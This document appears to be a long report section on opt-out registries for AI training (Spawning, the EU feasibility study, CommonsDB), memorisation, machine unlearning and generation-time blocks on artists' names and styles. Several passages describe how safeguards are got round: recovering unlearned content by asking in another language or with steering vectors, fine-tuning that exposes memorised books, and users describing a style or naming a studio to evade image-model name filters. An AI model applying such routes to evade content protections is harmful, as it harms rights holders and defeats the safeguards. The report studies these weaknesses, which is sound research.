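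Few entries came from people looking up and marking individual images. In March 2023 Spawning announced opt-outs for 80 million artworks. Open Future's *Spawning.ai announces to have collected opt-out requests for 80 million artworks* (2023) reports that users of Have I Been Trained had listed a little over 40,000 of them, and that the rest came through partnerships with platforms such as ArtStation, where artists post portfolios, and with large rights holders such as the picture agency Shutterstock.

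Many artists had never heard of the site and listing was slow, so the small number doesn't show that few objected. The large number is also an unreliable count of objections, because Open Future does not report whether the partner platforms asked each artist. Some entries may record a platform's decision, as default settings on hosted websites do. An agency may also opt out for commercial reasons. Shutterstock, for example, licenses pictures to AI developers, who have less reason to pay if they can take them for free.

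Spawning provided developers with an API (a service that other programs can query) and a software package called Data Diligence. Suppose LAION-5B linked to three copies of the heron picture, on the illustrator's own site, the magazine's site and the wallpaper site, and the illustrator had listed only the first two addresses. A developer would submit the dataset's addresses before downloading anything. The lookup would flag the two listed addresses and the developer would delete those rows, but the download would still fetch the picture from the wallpaper site.

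Data Diligence also read other machine-readable opt-outs, so a developer could check several kinds at once. Spawning claimed that this made developers compliant with the EU's text and data mining rules, but no one could guarantee that because the EU had not settled which forms of opt-out count.

Stability AI said before it trained Stable Diffusion 3 that it would respect the listed opt-outs. Spawning later reported that the company had done so for that model and for Stable Cascade, but gave no count of the images removed. Spawning also had an interest in showing that its registry worked.

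Even excluding every work on the full list would have removed little of Stability AI's training data. Eighty million entries are about 1.4% of LAION-5B's 5.8 billion rows, and a developer who trained on only part of the dataset would have found only some of them there. The episode shows that a large developer could filter by a central list without losing much data, but it is weaker evidence of what developers would do if most owners opted out.

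### What happened when Spawning stopped

The registry seems to have ended in the summer of 2025, though the evidence is thin. Keller wrote in January 2026 that Spawning had discontinued both the registry and ai.txt after the "apparent cessation" of the company's operations. In the same month Bitkom criticised the registry for "reported downtime" but did not mention a closure. Bitkom was assessing tools from a May 2025 study by the European Union Intellectual Property Office (EUIPO), so it may have been describing the registry as it was earlier. Neither cites an announcement by Spawning.

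The confusion is a sign of how fragile the arrangement was. A trade association was advising the European Commission on whether to require developers to consult a registry that may have shut down months earlier.

If a registry shuts down, a developer's software that queries it gets no response. If the software treats this as permission, tens of millions of opt-outs lapse at once. Treating it as refusal stops the developer from downloading anything until an engineer removes the check, and then the opt-outs lapse anyway. Developers who had saved a copy of the results could keep using it, but it would contain no new entries or corrections.

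The illustrator might not notice that Spawning's registry has gone offline. A line in her own robots.txt would still be in place, because the file is on her server. But her registry entries were in a private company's database, and she would have to list everything again in a comparable registry, if one existed. It is also unclear whether a reservation still counts under EU law when the only list that records it is offline.

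Bitkom concludes that any central registry is a single point of failure. This is true of a registry that developers can reach only through its owner's server, but less true of one that lets anybody keep a full, current copy, because the copies survive if the operator fails.

### Lists kept by an archive, an industry and a developer

In September 2025, Common Crawl (2025) announced that it would publish a list of every legal demand it had received from publishers to leave their material out of its archive. It explained that many people who build on the archive did not know about these demands.

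A robots.txt rule affects only Common Crawl's own crawler. A developer who had downloaded the archive years earlier could use the published list to remove a newspaper that had since objected. But nothing required developers to check the list, and its entries came from owners who had sent a legal request, which is easier for a publisher with a legal department than for an illustrator.

Common Crawl promised to keep the list up to date but later marked the announcement as obsolete, without giving a reason. The mark may apply only to the announcement, not the list. The organisation's website has also linked to the same post as "Opt-Out Ledger", which suggests a change of title more than a withdrawal. The notice does not make clear whether the list is still current.

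The music industry could build a registry on the recording codes it already uses. SoundExchange, a US organisation that collects royalties for recordings played on digital radio, announced plans in 2024 for a registry where owners would record whether developers may train on each recording. The registry would identify each recording by its International Standard Recording Code (ISRC), the same code that labels and streaming services use when they report it. The owner of a large catalogue could refuse training for thousands of recordings by supplying their codes, without searching for copies.

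Looking up recordings by ISRC works well for a developer who gets the codes with the music from a distributor. Audio files from the open web often have no code, so the developer must first identify the recording by its audio fingerprint. An ISRC also covers only one recording of a song. A songwriter who objects to training on the song itself cannot rely on a single code, because cover versions by other performers have different codes and owners.

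Some developers collect opt-out requests themselves. In September 2023, OpenAI introduced a form for artists who wanted to keep images out of the training of its future image generators. Artists had to submit a copy of each image. In May 2024, OpenAI announced Media Manager, a tool that would let owners of text, images, sound and video identify their works and specify whether OpenAI could train on them. The company aimed to have the tool in place by 2025 but missed that date.

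With a developer's own list, unlike a shared registry, there is no doubt about who is supposed to consult it. But rights holders have to submit each work to each developer separately, so an illustrator with 200 pictures has to make 1,000 submissions to reach five developers. The developer also controls the terms and can delay or abandon the opt-out tool while it continues training.

### The registry in the EU study

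The European Commission's feasibility study of July 2026 examined a shared list that would recognise works by their content. The Commission invited bids in February 2025 and awarded the contract that April, according to the Publications Office of the EU's *Study to assess the feasibility of a central registry* (2025). The researchers combined desk research with interviews, a survey and a workshop. Pinsent Masons reports that they found existing opt-outs "insufficiently effective in practice" in many cases, and that developers faced sometimes contradictory signals.

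The proposed registry would identify works mainly by ISCC, the open fingerprint standard. According to Wolters Kluwer, an owner would opt out by computing the work's ISCC, creating a record in the registry and attaching the rights reservation to it. To check a work, a developer would obtain the file, compute its ISCC and query the registry. Software could automate all of these steps.

The order of these steps is the main practical difference from Spawning's design:

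| | Spawning's registry | Registry in the EU study |
|---|---|---|
| What the owner lists | The web address of each copy | A code computed from the work |
| What the developer does | Looks up the address, then downloads the file | Downloads the file, computes its code, then looks it up |
| Copy at an unlisted address | Escapes | Matches if it is similar enough |
| New picture at a listed address | Is excluded by mistake | Matches only if it has its own entry |

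The illustrator could opt out the copy on the wallpaper site without having to find the site first. If she later changed her mind, she could edit one record, and the change would apply to every copy that the code matches. She couldn't do this with a tag inside the file, because she can't edit copies that other people hold.

A developer must copy a picture before it can compute a fingerprint and check it against the registry. The EU exception for text and data mining does not cover reserved works, and computing a fingerprint is a form of automated analysis, so one could argue that the check itself infringes. A separate EU exception for temporary copies might cover the check if the developer deletes the file immediately after a match. If courts decide it does not, the registry would need a specific rule allowing the check.

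The study describes a further check that avoids this difficulty, in which owners could register whole web sources and developers would exclude those sources before crawling. This resembles robots.txt or TDMRep, except that the rules are on a central list instead of on each site. It too would miss the nine copies elsewhere.

Any rights holder could register by filling in a form or importing records in bulk through an API. Bulk import matters to picture agencies, publishers and collecting societies because they already keep catalogues. The registry would store identifiers such as ISRCs and ISBNs alongside the ISCC. A record label could use the codes it already has, and an illustrator whose drawings have no industry number could still register.

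The study deliberately rules out a registry that stores the works, runs a licensing market or decides who owns what. Storing only fingerprints means owners don't have to hand over their pictures, but Bitkom warns that committing to a single fingerprint method is brittle because the methods keep changing. If the registry switched methods, it couldn't compute new fingerprints from the old ones, so every owner would have to submit every work again.

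Bitkom also says the ISCC is prone to false matches and expects similarity searches across the web to need a great deal of computing. The benchmark by Kazempourradi and colleagues supports the first complaint, at least for standard 64-bit image codes and product photographs. The second is less convincing when applied to computing the codes, since the same researchers estimate that computing PDQ fingerprints for five billion images would cost thousands of dollars. Searching a large list for near matches is harder, and the cost depends on how the registry answers queries.

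If each query takes a tenth of a second, five billion queries made one after another would take almost 16 years. Running a thousand queries at a time would cut this to about six days, which a developer could tolerate, but the registry would have to answer 10,000 queries a second for a single customer. Developers could avoid this by sending queries in batches or keeping a local copy of the list.

They would also need more than a yes-or-no answer. A registry might have to return how close the match is, which uses the owner refused, and who made the entry. Wolters Kluwer accepts that a true-or-false answer would be a "gross oversimplification".

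Conflicting entries are one reason. Suppose the magazine reserves all rights in the heron picture while the illustrator has licensed it to a developer. Both may be acting honestly, because the magazine may hold rights in the printed version and the illustrator in the original, and the two versions may have nearly identical codes. The study covers procedures for redress and disputes, but a registry that does not rule on ownership can't decide such a case on its merits. It could record both claims and leave the dispute to a court. Until the court rules, a cautious developer would probably drop the picture, losing little itself but possibly depriving the illustrator of her licence fee. People who file false claims would cause the same problem deliberately.

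### Who would run it

The study recommends testing a central search tool that connects to industry or national bodies, as Preiss reported when the study appeared. A Commission official gave more detail at a conference in Alicante on 14 September 2026. *Reflecting on the CommonsDB Final Conference* (McCarthy, 2026) reports that the EUIPO would run the central layer that answers queries, while collecting societies or national bodies would take registrations. The Commission plans a pilot with the EUIPO.

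Under this plan the illustrator might register through a collecting society for visual artists, which could check that she is a member and help her list her work. A developer would query one service without needing to know which society made the entry. An illustrator who belongs to no society would need another way to register, since the study's aim is for registration to be open to every rights holder.

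The EUIPO already runs a similar service for trademarks, TMView, which searches more than 140 million of them without taking over the underlying data. The copyright project is harder, though, because TMView draws on registers where public offices have recorded who holds each mark. Copyright arises without registration, so no office has a list of illustrators and their drawings.

Information on copyright works is scattered across hundreds of private and public databases, McCarthy reports. An EUIPO study surveyed these databases and was published on 28 May 2026, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The EUIPO's Metadata Mapping Study*. The EUIPO study proposes a shared layer with the working name CopyrightView, in which each provider keeps authority over its own records. In Common Crawl's *CommonsDB, ISCC, Spaghetti, and Meatballs*, an engineer at the web archive argues that a code computed from the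 work could connect these databases without a prior agreement on who issues identifiers.

Keller and Posth (2026), in *From a Registry to a Registry Ecosystem*, argue that both studies left governance unresolved. They want many specialised registries, each close to the people who know the works and can verify claims and correct mistakes. The EUIPO would set standards, certify registries that meet them, and combine their records into one authoritative view. Their legal annex examines which of these tasks the EUIPO could take on under its current mandate and which would need new legislation.

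Certification would matter a good deal in such a system, because if ten bodies can enter opt-outs and one of them checks nothing, the whole list is only as reliable as that body. Federation also adds a risk that Spawning's design did not have. An owner might register with a body that later loses its certificate, and somebody would have to decide whether that body's entries remain valid. Keller and Posth have a stake in the outcome, since Keller's organisation led the pilot on which they base their proposal and Posth's company, Liccium, took part in it.

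### What the CommonsDB pilot tested

That pilot, CommonsDB, registers works that anyone may reuse because copyright has expired or the owner has granted an open licence. The EU helped to fund it. In 18 months its operators recorded about 6.5 million declarations from five suppliers, including the Rijksmuseum and the National Gallery of Denmark. The target was five million. Keller and Posth call it the largest known public registry built on the ISCC.

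Each declaration has a timestamp and a cryptographic signature that links it to the institution that made it. Users can keep a synchronised copy of the whole list on their own machines. At the Alicante conference, Posth showed the full list of 6.5 million records running on a Mac mini, a small desktop computer.

A local copy of the list would solve several problems that Bitkom raises. Lookups wouldn't need to go over the internet or stop during a central outage, and the list would survive if its operator closed. Developers may also prefer a local copy because no outsider sees which works they are checking. That privacy is a drawback for owners, since a central log of queries could show whether a developer consulted the list.

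The CommonsDB pilot is good evidence that the software works with several million records, but much weaker evidence that it would work for opt-outs. Spawning's registry had about 12 times as many entries in its first months. CommonsDB's suppliers were also established institutions with good catalogues and no commercial reason to make false claims, whereas an opt-out registry would have to accept claims from people it doesn't know who have money at stake.

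Failing to recognise an altered copy also does more harm in an opt-out registry than in CommonsDB. If CommonsDB misses an open-licensed painting, the developer can find another picture to use, but if an opt-out registry misses the heron, the developer trains on it against the illustrator's wishes.

### Whether it is worth the money

STM, an association of academic publishers, doubts that the registry would justify its cost. In its statement *EU Commission publishes feasibility study on TDM right reservation registry*, STM accepts that a registry would help owners express rights reservations and help AI companies find them. But STM says it would be "expensive to build and maintain" and would not settle concerns about whether the companies comply.

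STM gives no cost figure. The study includes indicative cost scenarios, and the CommonsDB demonstration suggests that storing and searching the codes need not be the main expense. Staff probably would be, because people have to check who is registering, deal with disputes and help owners who can't compute a fingerprint themselves. Staff costs depend more on the number of claimants and disputes than on the number of files. A registry that skipped most of this work could be cheap, but developers would have good reason to distrust its entries.

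How much a registry helps a rightsholder also depends on where the copies of their work are. An academic publisher can already put a reservation on its own platform, which holds the authoritative copy of each article, so a registry mainly helps it with copies elsewhere. A registry helps the illustrator much more, because she has only one site and doesn't control the nine copies elsewhere. However, she is less able to pay for a registry.

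STM's point about compliance is correct but incomplete. A developer who ignores robots.txt can also ignore a database, but some developers fail to comply because they don't find the opt-out, and a registry would reduce those failures. At present, a developer can plausibly argue that it had no practical way to discover that an artist objected to training on a copy posted on somebody else's blog. That argument would be hard to maintain if the developer could have checked an official registry.

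Timestamps would also help with proof. If the illustrator registered the heron picture in March and a developer downloaded its training images in June, the timestamp would show that she objected first. She would still have to show that the picture was among those images.

A central registry's effect would depend largely on whether developers had to consult it. The AI Act's call for state-of-the-art technology could be read to include an official list, but the act names no registry. Signatories of the Code of Practice would have to follow a registry only if it were approved by a standards body or through the stalled EU process on protocols. The Disruptive Competition Project considers none of the seven solutions under discussion in that process fit for purpose. Without a duty to use the registry, it would depend on developers choosing to do so, as Spawning's did.

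Making registration compulsory for owners would raise a different objection, because the Berne Convention bans formalities. The European Commission wrote before the study appeared that it wanted to avoid circumventing the convention. It therefore describes the registry as a complementary means, and owners could still use robots.txt, tags or anything else the law accepts. Developers would have to check the registry in addition to these other mechanisms. The same engineer at Common Crawl calls it "a meatball on top of the spaghetti" of existing mechanisms, but expects it to be useful if it is federated and uses the ISCC.

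The UK considered a do-not-train registry in its December 2024 consultation but has since shelved the broader plan that included it. Respondents had complained that individuals and small firms would be burdened by having to opt out across many platforms and copies. Fingerprints would reduce that burden, since the owner of a work posted at ten addresses could register one code instead, or a few if some copies are cropped or mirrored. Owners would still have to hear of the registry, trust it and enter their work before training begins.

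Creative Commons, the organisation behind the best-known open licences, promotes sharing but also supports an EU registry. Its *Key Issues* (2026), an October outline for a Commission consultation, proposes the registry together with a standard for opt-outs. Its reasons are that nobody has agreed on a standard, that developers do not respect existing tools such as robots.txt, and that the copyright status of a work is hard to determine. The last problem affects people who want to reuse works as much as people who want to withhold them, and a registry that recorded both permissions and refusals could serve both groups.

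The Commission has not committed to a permanent registry. It will consider the study alongside the EUIPO's work on copyright databases, according to *New study on the establishment of an EU-level text and data mining*, from the Greek copyright office OPI. The pilot could measure figures that the study could only estimate, such as how many individual owners register themselves rather than through a platform, and how many entries are disputed.

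## What leaving works out of training does to a model's output

If every developer consulted a registry and kept every copy of the listed works out of its training sets, this would help a good deal against word-for-word copying. It would help much less against the use of facts or the imitation of a style, because a model can learn those from other sources.

### Copying depends on repetition

A language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in its training text. If the same passage appears often enough in that text, the model may learn to reproduce it word for word. *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026) calls repetition "one of the clearest predictors of memorization".

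Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) measured the effect in *Hubble* by planting texts in training data. They trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens, and inserted book passages, biographies and other texts up to 256 times each. They chose the number of copies at random to separate the effect of repetition from that of a passage being easy to guess. Models memorised a text better the more often it appeared, and the larger models needed fewer copies. The same number of copies had less effect in the 500-billion-token training set.

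When Wikipedia passages appeared four times in 100 billion tokens, the 8-billion-parameter model assigned them a measurably higher probability than passages it had never seen, but a test of word-for-word recall showed no difference until 16 copies. Leaving out a text that appears once or twice may therefore change nothing a user could notice. The effect can be large for a much-copied text, but only if the developer finds most of the copies.

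*Merlin* (2026) cites research in which near-duplicates of a text added about 0.8 times as much memorisation as exact duplicates. At that rate, if a poem appears in 100 exact copies and 100 slightly altered ones, a filter that removes only the exact copies leaves the equivalent of 80 exact copies out of 180, or 44% of the original exposure. *Merlin* also cites a finding that removing duplicated text cuts verbatim memorisation about tenfold. Ordinary dataset cleaning can therefore provide much of the protection against copying that an owner might want from an opt-out.

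*Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2025) tested whether removing text from the training data stops a model from reproducing it. The researchers trained a model, collected 50-token passages whose second half it could complete from the first, deleted every exact occurrence of these passages from the data and trained a new model from scratch. The new model still completed about 40% of them. When the researchers also deleted partial matches, the figure fell to about 1%. Most of the passages that a retrained model could still complete had near-duplicates or shorter fragments elsewhere in the data, or followed a pattern, such as counting, that a model can continue without having seen the text.

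The 40% figure may overstate how much of a novel a model could still reproduce after the novel was left out of training. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the removal step with 1,000 passages and another model, and found that many of the memorised texts were licences, which tend to circulate in many similar versions.

Famous books are a harder case. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reports a strong correlation (0.70) between a book's popularity and how much of it models had memorised. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B could reproduce passages of up to 2,680 words. Wei and colleagues found little difference between popular and unpopular books when both were planted in training data equally often, so popularity probably matters mainly because popular books have more copies online. The longest passages that models reproduced in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* were nearly absent from two large datasets built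 from Common Crawl, which suggests that the models had trained on whole books from another source. A robots.txt rule on the publisher's website would not have kept those copies out of training.

A developer can also reduce copying without leaving any works out of training. *Apertus* (2025), the technical report on an openly documented Swiss model, describes a training method that skips about 2% of tokens when it scores the model's predictions. The model isn't trained to predict those tokens in that passage, so it tends to diverge from the original text when reproducing it. This helps protect a novelist against verbatim copying, but the novel is still used for training.

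### General ability without the opted-out pages

In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test of honouring opt-outs. They started with FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages taken from Common Crawl, and removed every page that disallowed AI crawlers in robots.txt as of January 2025, which cut the collection by 8%. They then trained one 1.5-billion-parameter model on the full collection and another on the filtered one. For a third model, they also removed 1,158 news sites, to simulate all news publishers opting out.

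Each model trained on 100 billion tokens:

| Training data | Average score on ten general tests | Longest match with New York Times articles | Correct answers about those articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pages | 42.5 | 23.11 | 28.9% |
| Without opted-out pages | 42.8 | 21.27 | 27.5% |
| Also without the news sites | 42.6 | 21.06 | 27.3% |

The general scores are nearly equal. The filtered model's small lead comes from one test, Winogrande, on which it scored 57.5 against the full model's 52.2. Without that test, the averages are 41.1 for the filtered model and 41.4 for the full model. The filtered model did worse on facts from tables and lists, and on false statements written to mislead.

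Copying from the Times fell only slightly, but small models memorise little, so it had little room to fall. On the factual questions, all three models scored close to 25%, the score expected from guessing among four options. DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, answered 91.7% correctly without seeing the articles, although it had also written the questions. We can't tell from models this small how much a large model would lose.

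The filter also left many copies behind. In the full collection, 0.354% of documents shared a run of 50 consecutive words or word parts with a Times article. Filtering reduced that share by only a quarter, to 0.267%. Fan and colleagues found, for example, Times articles that blogs had republished. Such copies help explain why removing news sites had so little effect on what the models knew. The illustrator has the same problem with her nine copies elsewhere.

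Medicine was the clearest exception. The researchers took a filtered model that had trained on 1.6 trillion tokens and trained it on another 100 billion, with or without opted-out medical pages. Including those pages raised its score from 61.4 to 63.0 on questions drawn from biomedical research, and from 44.5 to 46.9 on a set of health and science claims. But in a shorter run, adding them slightly lowered the biomedical research score. The medical sites also supplied about ten times as much text as the opted-out news sites, so the comparison doesn't show that medical text helps more per page than news.

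The full and filtered models were trained on the same amount of text, so the experiment measures the effect of losing particular pages. It doesn't measure the effect of a shortage of text, which a developer who already uses most of the web might face.

Honouring opt-outs is at least feasible for larger models. The developers of Apertus applied robots.txt files from January 2025 to pages collected since 2013, treating a missing file as permission. This removed about 8% of the English tokens and 4% of the multilingual ones. They then trained models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. They did not train matching models on the unfiltered data, so nobody knows how the filter affected performance.

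*The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) describes two 7-billion-parameter models trained only on public-domain and openly licensed text from 30 sources. They performed about as well as Llama 1 and Llama 2 models of the same size trained with similar amounts of computation. Those Llama models date from 2023, so the result doesn't establish that such text would be enough for today's best models.

Model output may also get worse as more sites opt out. In *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) sampled FineWeb-Edu pages from the million most visited sites. More than 20% of the tokens collected before 2024 came from pages that blocked Common Crawl by August 2025. They also cite an audit of another web dataset, C4, which found that robots.txt restricted 5% of the text, while websites' terms of service restricted 45%. If courts decide that plain-language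 terms are valid opt-outs, developers could have to remove far more than Fan and colleagues' 8%.

### Names and styles

An image model imitates a named artist only after training on enough of their work. Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?*, estimated how much is enough for three early versions of Stable Diffusion. They counted the training images for each of hundreds of artists and well-known people, and generated 1,000 images per name. When they plotted resemblance against the number of training images, it jumped at between 200 and 600 images, depending on the model and on whether the subject was a style or a face.

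If the illustrator has 40 pictures online at ten addresses each, a dataset could contain 400 images of her work, which is within that range. Blocking crawlers from her own site would remove one copy of each picture and leave 360. A registry that recognised every copy could leave almost none, and her name in a prompt would then probably have little effect. This assumes that every caption names her and that a tenth copy of a picture affects the model as much as a new picture. The threshold is an estimate from comparing different artists, because training a separate model for each number of images would have cost too much.

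Newer models already respond less to artists' names. *Identifying Prompted Artist Names from Generated Images* (2025) found that these names often had little or no effect in Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux, and suggested that the developers may have filtered the training data. Stable Diffusion 3, an earlier release in the same family, had left out images on Spawning's list. But a developer could also weaken a name's effect by keeping the pictures and removing names from their captions. A user might still get the style by describing it, which for the illustrator could mean asking for loose ink lines, pale washes and long-legged birds in bright clothes.

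Ren and colleagues' photograph-only model shows how little art a model needs in order to imitate a painter's style. To teach it a style, they trained a small set of extra parameters with two goals. The model had to reproduce the painter's works when a prompt included a special style phrase, and otherwise generate the same images as before. The second goal keeps the style separate from the subject, so a user can apply the style to scenes the artist never painted.

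The adapted model scored 0.34 on an automatic measure of style similarity, compared with 0.22 for Stable Diffusion 1.4 when prompted with the artist's name. The researchers also estimated which training images had most influenced each result. For a picture in the style of Matisse, the five most influential were all ordinary photographs. These estimates are approximate, but they suggest a model can build a style partly by using colours and shapes learned from other kinds of images.

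StyleAligned, the style-copying method that beat the adapted model in the user study, needs no further training and depends more on the underlying model's earlier exposure to art. It scored 0.47 with Stable Diffusion but only 0.22 with the photograph-only model.

One artist's absence may be hard to notice in a model's output. *Ablation Based Counterfactuals* (2024) found that it became harder to attribute a generated image to particular training data as the training set grew. If one wildlife illustrator opts out, a model can learn much the same things from the others, but its images of wildlife might get worse if nearly all of them opt out.

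### Opting out after training

A finished model doesn't store the heron picture as a separate file that can be deleted, so the only generally exact way to remove its influence is to retrain the model without it. According to Ren and colleagues, training Stable Diffusion 1.4 took 150,000 chip-hours on Nvidia A100s. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, each retraining would cost $300,000.

Murata, Takida and colleagues (2026), in *What If This Source Had Never Been Used?*, designed an image model that allows exact removal. It has a shared base model and a separate component for each source, such as an artist's portfolio. Each component trains only on its own source and scores how relevant a prompt is to that source. In simplified form, the weight of source *g* is

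weight of *g* = *r*(*g*) / (*w*₀ + sum of all the sources' scores),

where *r*(*g*) is its relevance score and *w*₀ is a constant that limits the components' influence when none of them fits the prompt. Suppose *w*₀ is 1 and someone asks for a heron. The illustrator's component scores 6, another bird painter's scores 3, and a portrait painter's scores 0. Their weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0. If the illustrator withdraws, the developer deletes her component, and the bird painter's weight rises to 3/4, or 0.75. The result is identical to that of a model built without her, because her pictures never influenced the other components.

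When a prompt needed two sources, such as a character and an artist, the new method used both in up to 64% of images, compared with at most 26% for earlier methods that also allowed exact removal. The tests used invented characters and virtual artists. The method can't be added to a model that has already trained on all the data together, and it can't remove a picture that the shared base model has learned.

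Machine unlearning edits a finished model instead. One common approach reverses the usual training goal for the unwanted text, adjusting the parameters until the model assigns that text a low probability. Other approaches add a second goal to preserve the model's remaining abilities. All of them take much less computation than retraining, but a model can stop producing a text and still retain what it learned from that text.

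*Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) found that asking a model in one language could sometimes recover content it had unlearned in another. The researchers also recovered such content with steering vectors, which are adjustments to a model's internal signals while it runs. They knew of no wide use of unlearning in publicly released models as of June 2026. *Forget What Comes Next* (2026), which proposes a newer method, warns that passing current benchmarks does not prove that the information can never be recovered.

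Those benchmarks also don't cover everything that matters to many owners. *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* (2026) explains that they mostly test for exact or nearly exact wording. A model may pass a test on a novel and still reproduce material from fan fiction based on it. The benchmarks also don't test whether the model can still imitate the author's style.

Unlearning can also remove too much. *What to Forget in Unlearning?* (2026) examined how to choose the texts a developer uses for unlearning after a request. The aim was to stop a model from reciting a work while preserving its knowledge of facts about the work, such as a novel's author and plot. In some tests, unlearning also suppressed text that nobody had asked to remove, and it substantially weakened some models' other abilities. Removing the facts as well, if an owner wants that, is harder, and those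 facts probably also appear in reviews and encyclopedias.

Models can also forget during ordinary training. When Wei and colleagues planted texts only in the first quarter of a training run, the finished model had not memorised them. Texts planted only in the last quarter were easier to extract than texts spread over the whole run. A developer could therefore reduce copying by training on sensitive works early, but this would not help someone who objects to any training on their work.

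### How excluded works come back

One route is fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on a small collection, as Ren and colleagues did to add painters' styles. Fine-tuning can also expose text from a model's earlier training. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, fine-tuned models reproduced passages of copyrighted books, often from parts of the book that the prompt didn't concern and so couldn't have supplied. A model that refuses to reproduce a book may therefore still have much of its text in its parameters.

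The second route is live fetching, which a do-not-train list doesn't cover. An assistant that can read an article while answering hardly needs to have been trained on it. When Fan and colleagues gave DeepSeek-R1 the relevant Times articles, it answered 99.0% of their questions correctly.

Many site owners have not refused fetching. Lawenda found that opt-outs covered only training in 93% of Czech cases, 86% of Slovak cases, and between 45% and 75% of cases in Poland, Hungary and Germany. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 10.6% of the million most visited websites blocked GPTBot but only 6.5% blocked ChatGPT-User.

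Fetched pages can also get into training data. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti point out that if an assistant quotes a fetched article in a conversation with a user, and the company later trains on that conversation, the next model may learn from the article even though the publisher blocked GPTBot. A filter that checks only the addresses of crawled pages would miss the quotation. The company could prevent this by removing fetched text from conversations before training on them.

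### What the opt-outs leave behind

Opt-outs also change the mix of text that remains, because some kinds of publisher opt out far more often than others. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti examined the robots.txt files of 3,668 news outlets that the website Media Bias/Fact Check had rated for political position and accuracy:

| Rating of outlet | Share blocking GPTBot |
|---|---|
| Politically neutral | 58.0% |
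| Left-leaning | 19.6% |
| Right-leaning | 4.1% |
| High factual reporting | 55.4% |
| Mixed factual reporting | 8.4% |
| Low factual reporting | 3.7% |

*Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) similarly found that, among sites with a robots.txt file, 60.0% of reputable news sites barred at least one AI crawler from the whole site, compared with 9.1% of misinformation sites. A developer who honours every opt-out and makes no other changes to the training data will therefore lose a larger share of reputable news than of misinformation.

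Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that the share of tokens from "hyperpartisan" sites in FineWeb, the larger dataset from which FineWeb-Edu comes, rose from 27.7% in 2020 to 31.0% in 2025. They do not claim that opt-outs caused the rise. The period began before OpenAI announced GPTBot in 2023, and other changes in the web or in Common Crawl's methods could also have contributed.

For this measurement, a site counted as hyperpartisan if mostly Democrats or mostly Republicans had shared it on Twitter. Word pairs typical of the left-leaning group included "Grants" with "NIH" (the main US funder of medical research) and "Student" with "Yale". The category seems to include university and research pages as well as partisan commentary, so part of the increase may be harmless.

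The share of FineWeb text that passed an automatic test of educational quality rose from an average of 8.3% before 2022 to 9.7% afterwards. But the test doesn't measure political balance or accuracy, and the study covered only English datasets.

Neither Bouchaud and Ramaciotti nor Fan and colleagues tested whether opt-outs made a model's answers more partisan. Fan and colleagues found that removing all 1,158 news sites did not lower their model's score on questions about political claims. But the filtered model was worse at resisting misleading statements, and they think newspaper articles would have helped. Even if a small model's test scores stay level, opt-outs could still change a larger model's tone or choice of topics.

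Developers can correct some of the imbalance while respecting every opt-out. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti suggest adjusting how often a developer samples from the remaining sites, so that the mix stays close to that of the web before the blocks. For example, if neutral outlets fell from half of the news text to a third, using each of their remaining articles twice would restore the balance. Repetition would also make the model more likely to memorise those articles, which would put publishers that had not opted out at greater risk of having their work copied.

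Developers with money can buy the missing text. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that publishers including the Wall Street Journal, the Washington Post and Le Monde let in OpenAI's crawlers under licensing agreements but blocked those of other companies. The same opt-outs can therefore leave a small developer with a more partisan selection of news than a large one.

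## Blocking works, styles, characters and names at generation

Leaving a work out of training does not guarantee that a model will never produce something like it, so some owners also ask for a do-not-generate block. The company running the model can apply one in five ways:

| Method | What someone has to list | What the system checks | Main cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt list | Names of characters, artists or people | The user's words | Keeping the list current | Descriptions that avoid the name |
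| Prompt rewriting | Usually only a general rule | The user's words, which a language model then replaces | An extra model call per request | Telling details that survive the rewrite |
| Trained-in refusal | Example requests | Nothing separate, because the model itself declines | Training and testing before release | Requests unlike the examples |
| Output comparison | Reference works or subjects | The finished text, picture or video | A check on every output | Loose resemblance and unlisted works |
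| Concept removal | Concepts to remove | Nothing, because the change is in the weights | Editing and retesting the model | Concepts that return after further training |

Services often combine these methods and disclose little about them. *Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models* (Hoag, Modas and colleagues, 2026) notes that OpenAI's documentation for its image model DALL·E 3 lists five safety measures, and that only the description of prompt rewriting mentions intellectual property.

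### Lists of names and styles

A prompt list costs almost nothing to run, since a program only has to look for the listed names. But users can often describe what they want instead of naming it. When Bloomberg News tested DALL·E 3 through ChatGPT in 2023, the service declined to draw Spider-Man and offered a generic spider-themed hero, which could still look like him. It also declined to imitate living artists, but detailed descriptions could evoke certain styles, according to Bloomberg Law's *Dall-E 3 Is Stoking an Artist Revolt Against AI Scraping* (2023). Reid Southen, a film concept artist, said OpenAI's approach felt like "a charade".

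In March 2025, users of ChatGPT's new image generator posted large numbers of pictures on social media in the style of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation company. OpenAI said that it refused the styles of individual living artists but allowed broader studio styles. The rule covered Hayao Miyazaki, who co-founded Ghibli and directed many of its best-known films, because he was alive, but users could get much the same look by naming the studio. Copyright doesn't explain the distinction, because it generally protects neither kind of style. OpenAI later applied the living-artist rule to its video model Sora 2, but the model's demonstration included the Ghibli style, as Jackson (2025) reports in *OpenAI's Sora 2 Will Not Recreate Your Copyrighted Character*.

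The rule protects the illustrator only if the service recognises her name as that of a living artist. A registry could supply the name, but users could still describe her style without naming her.

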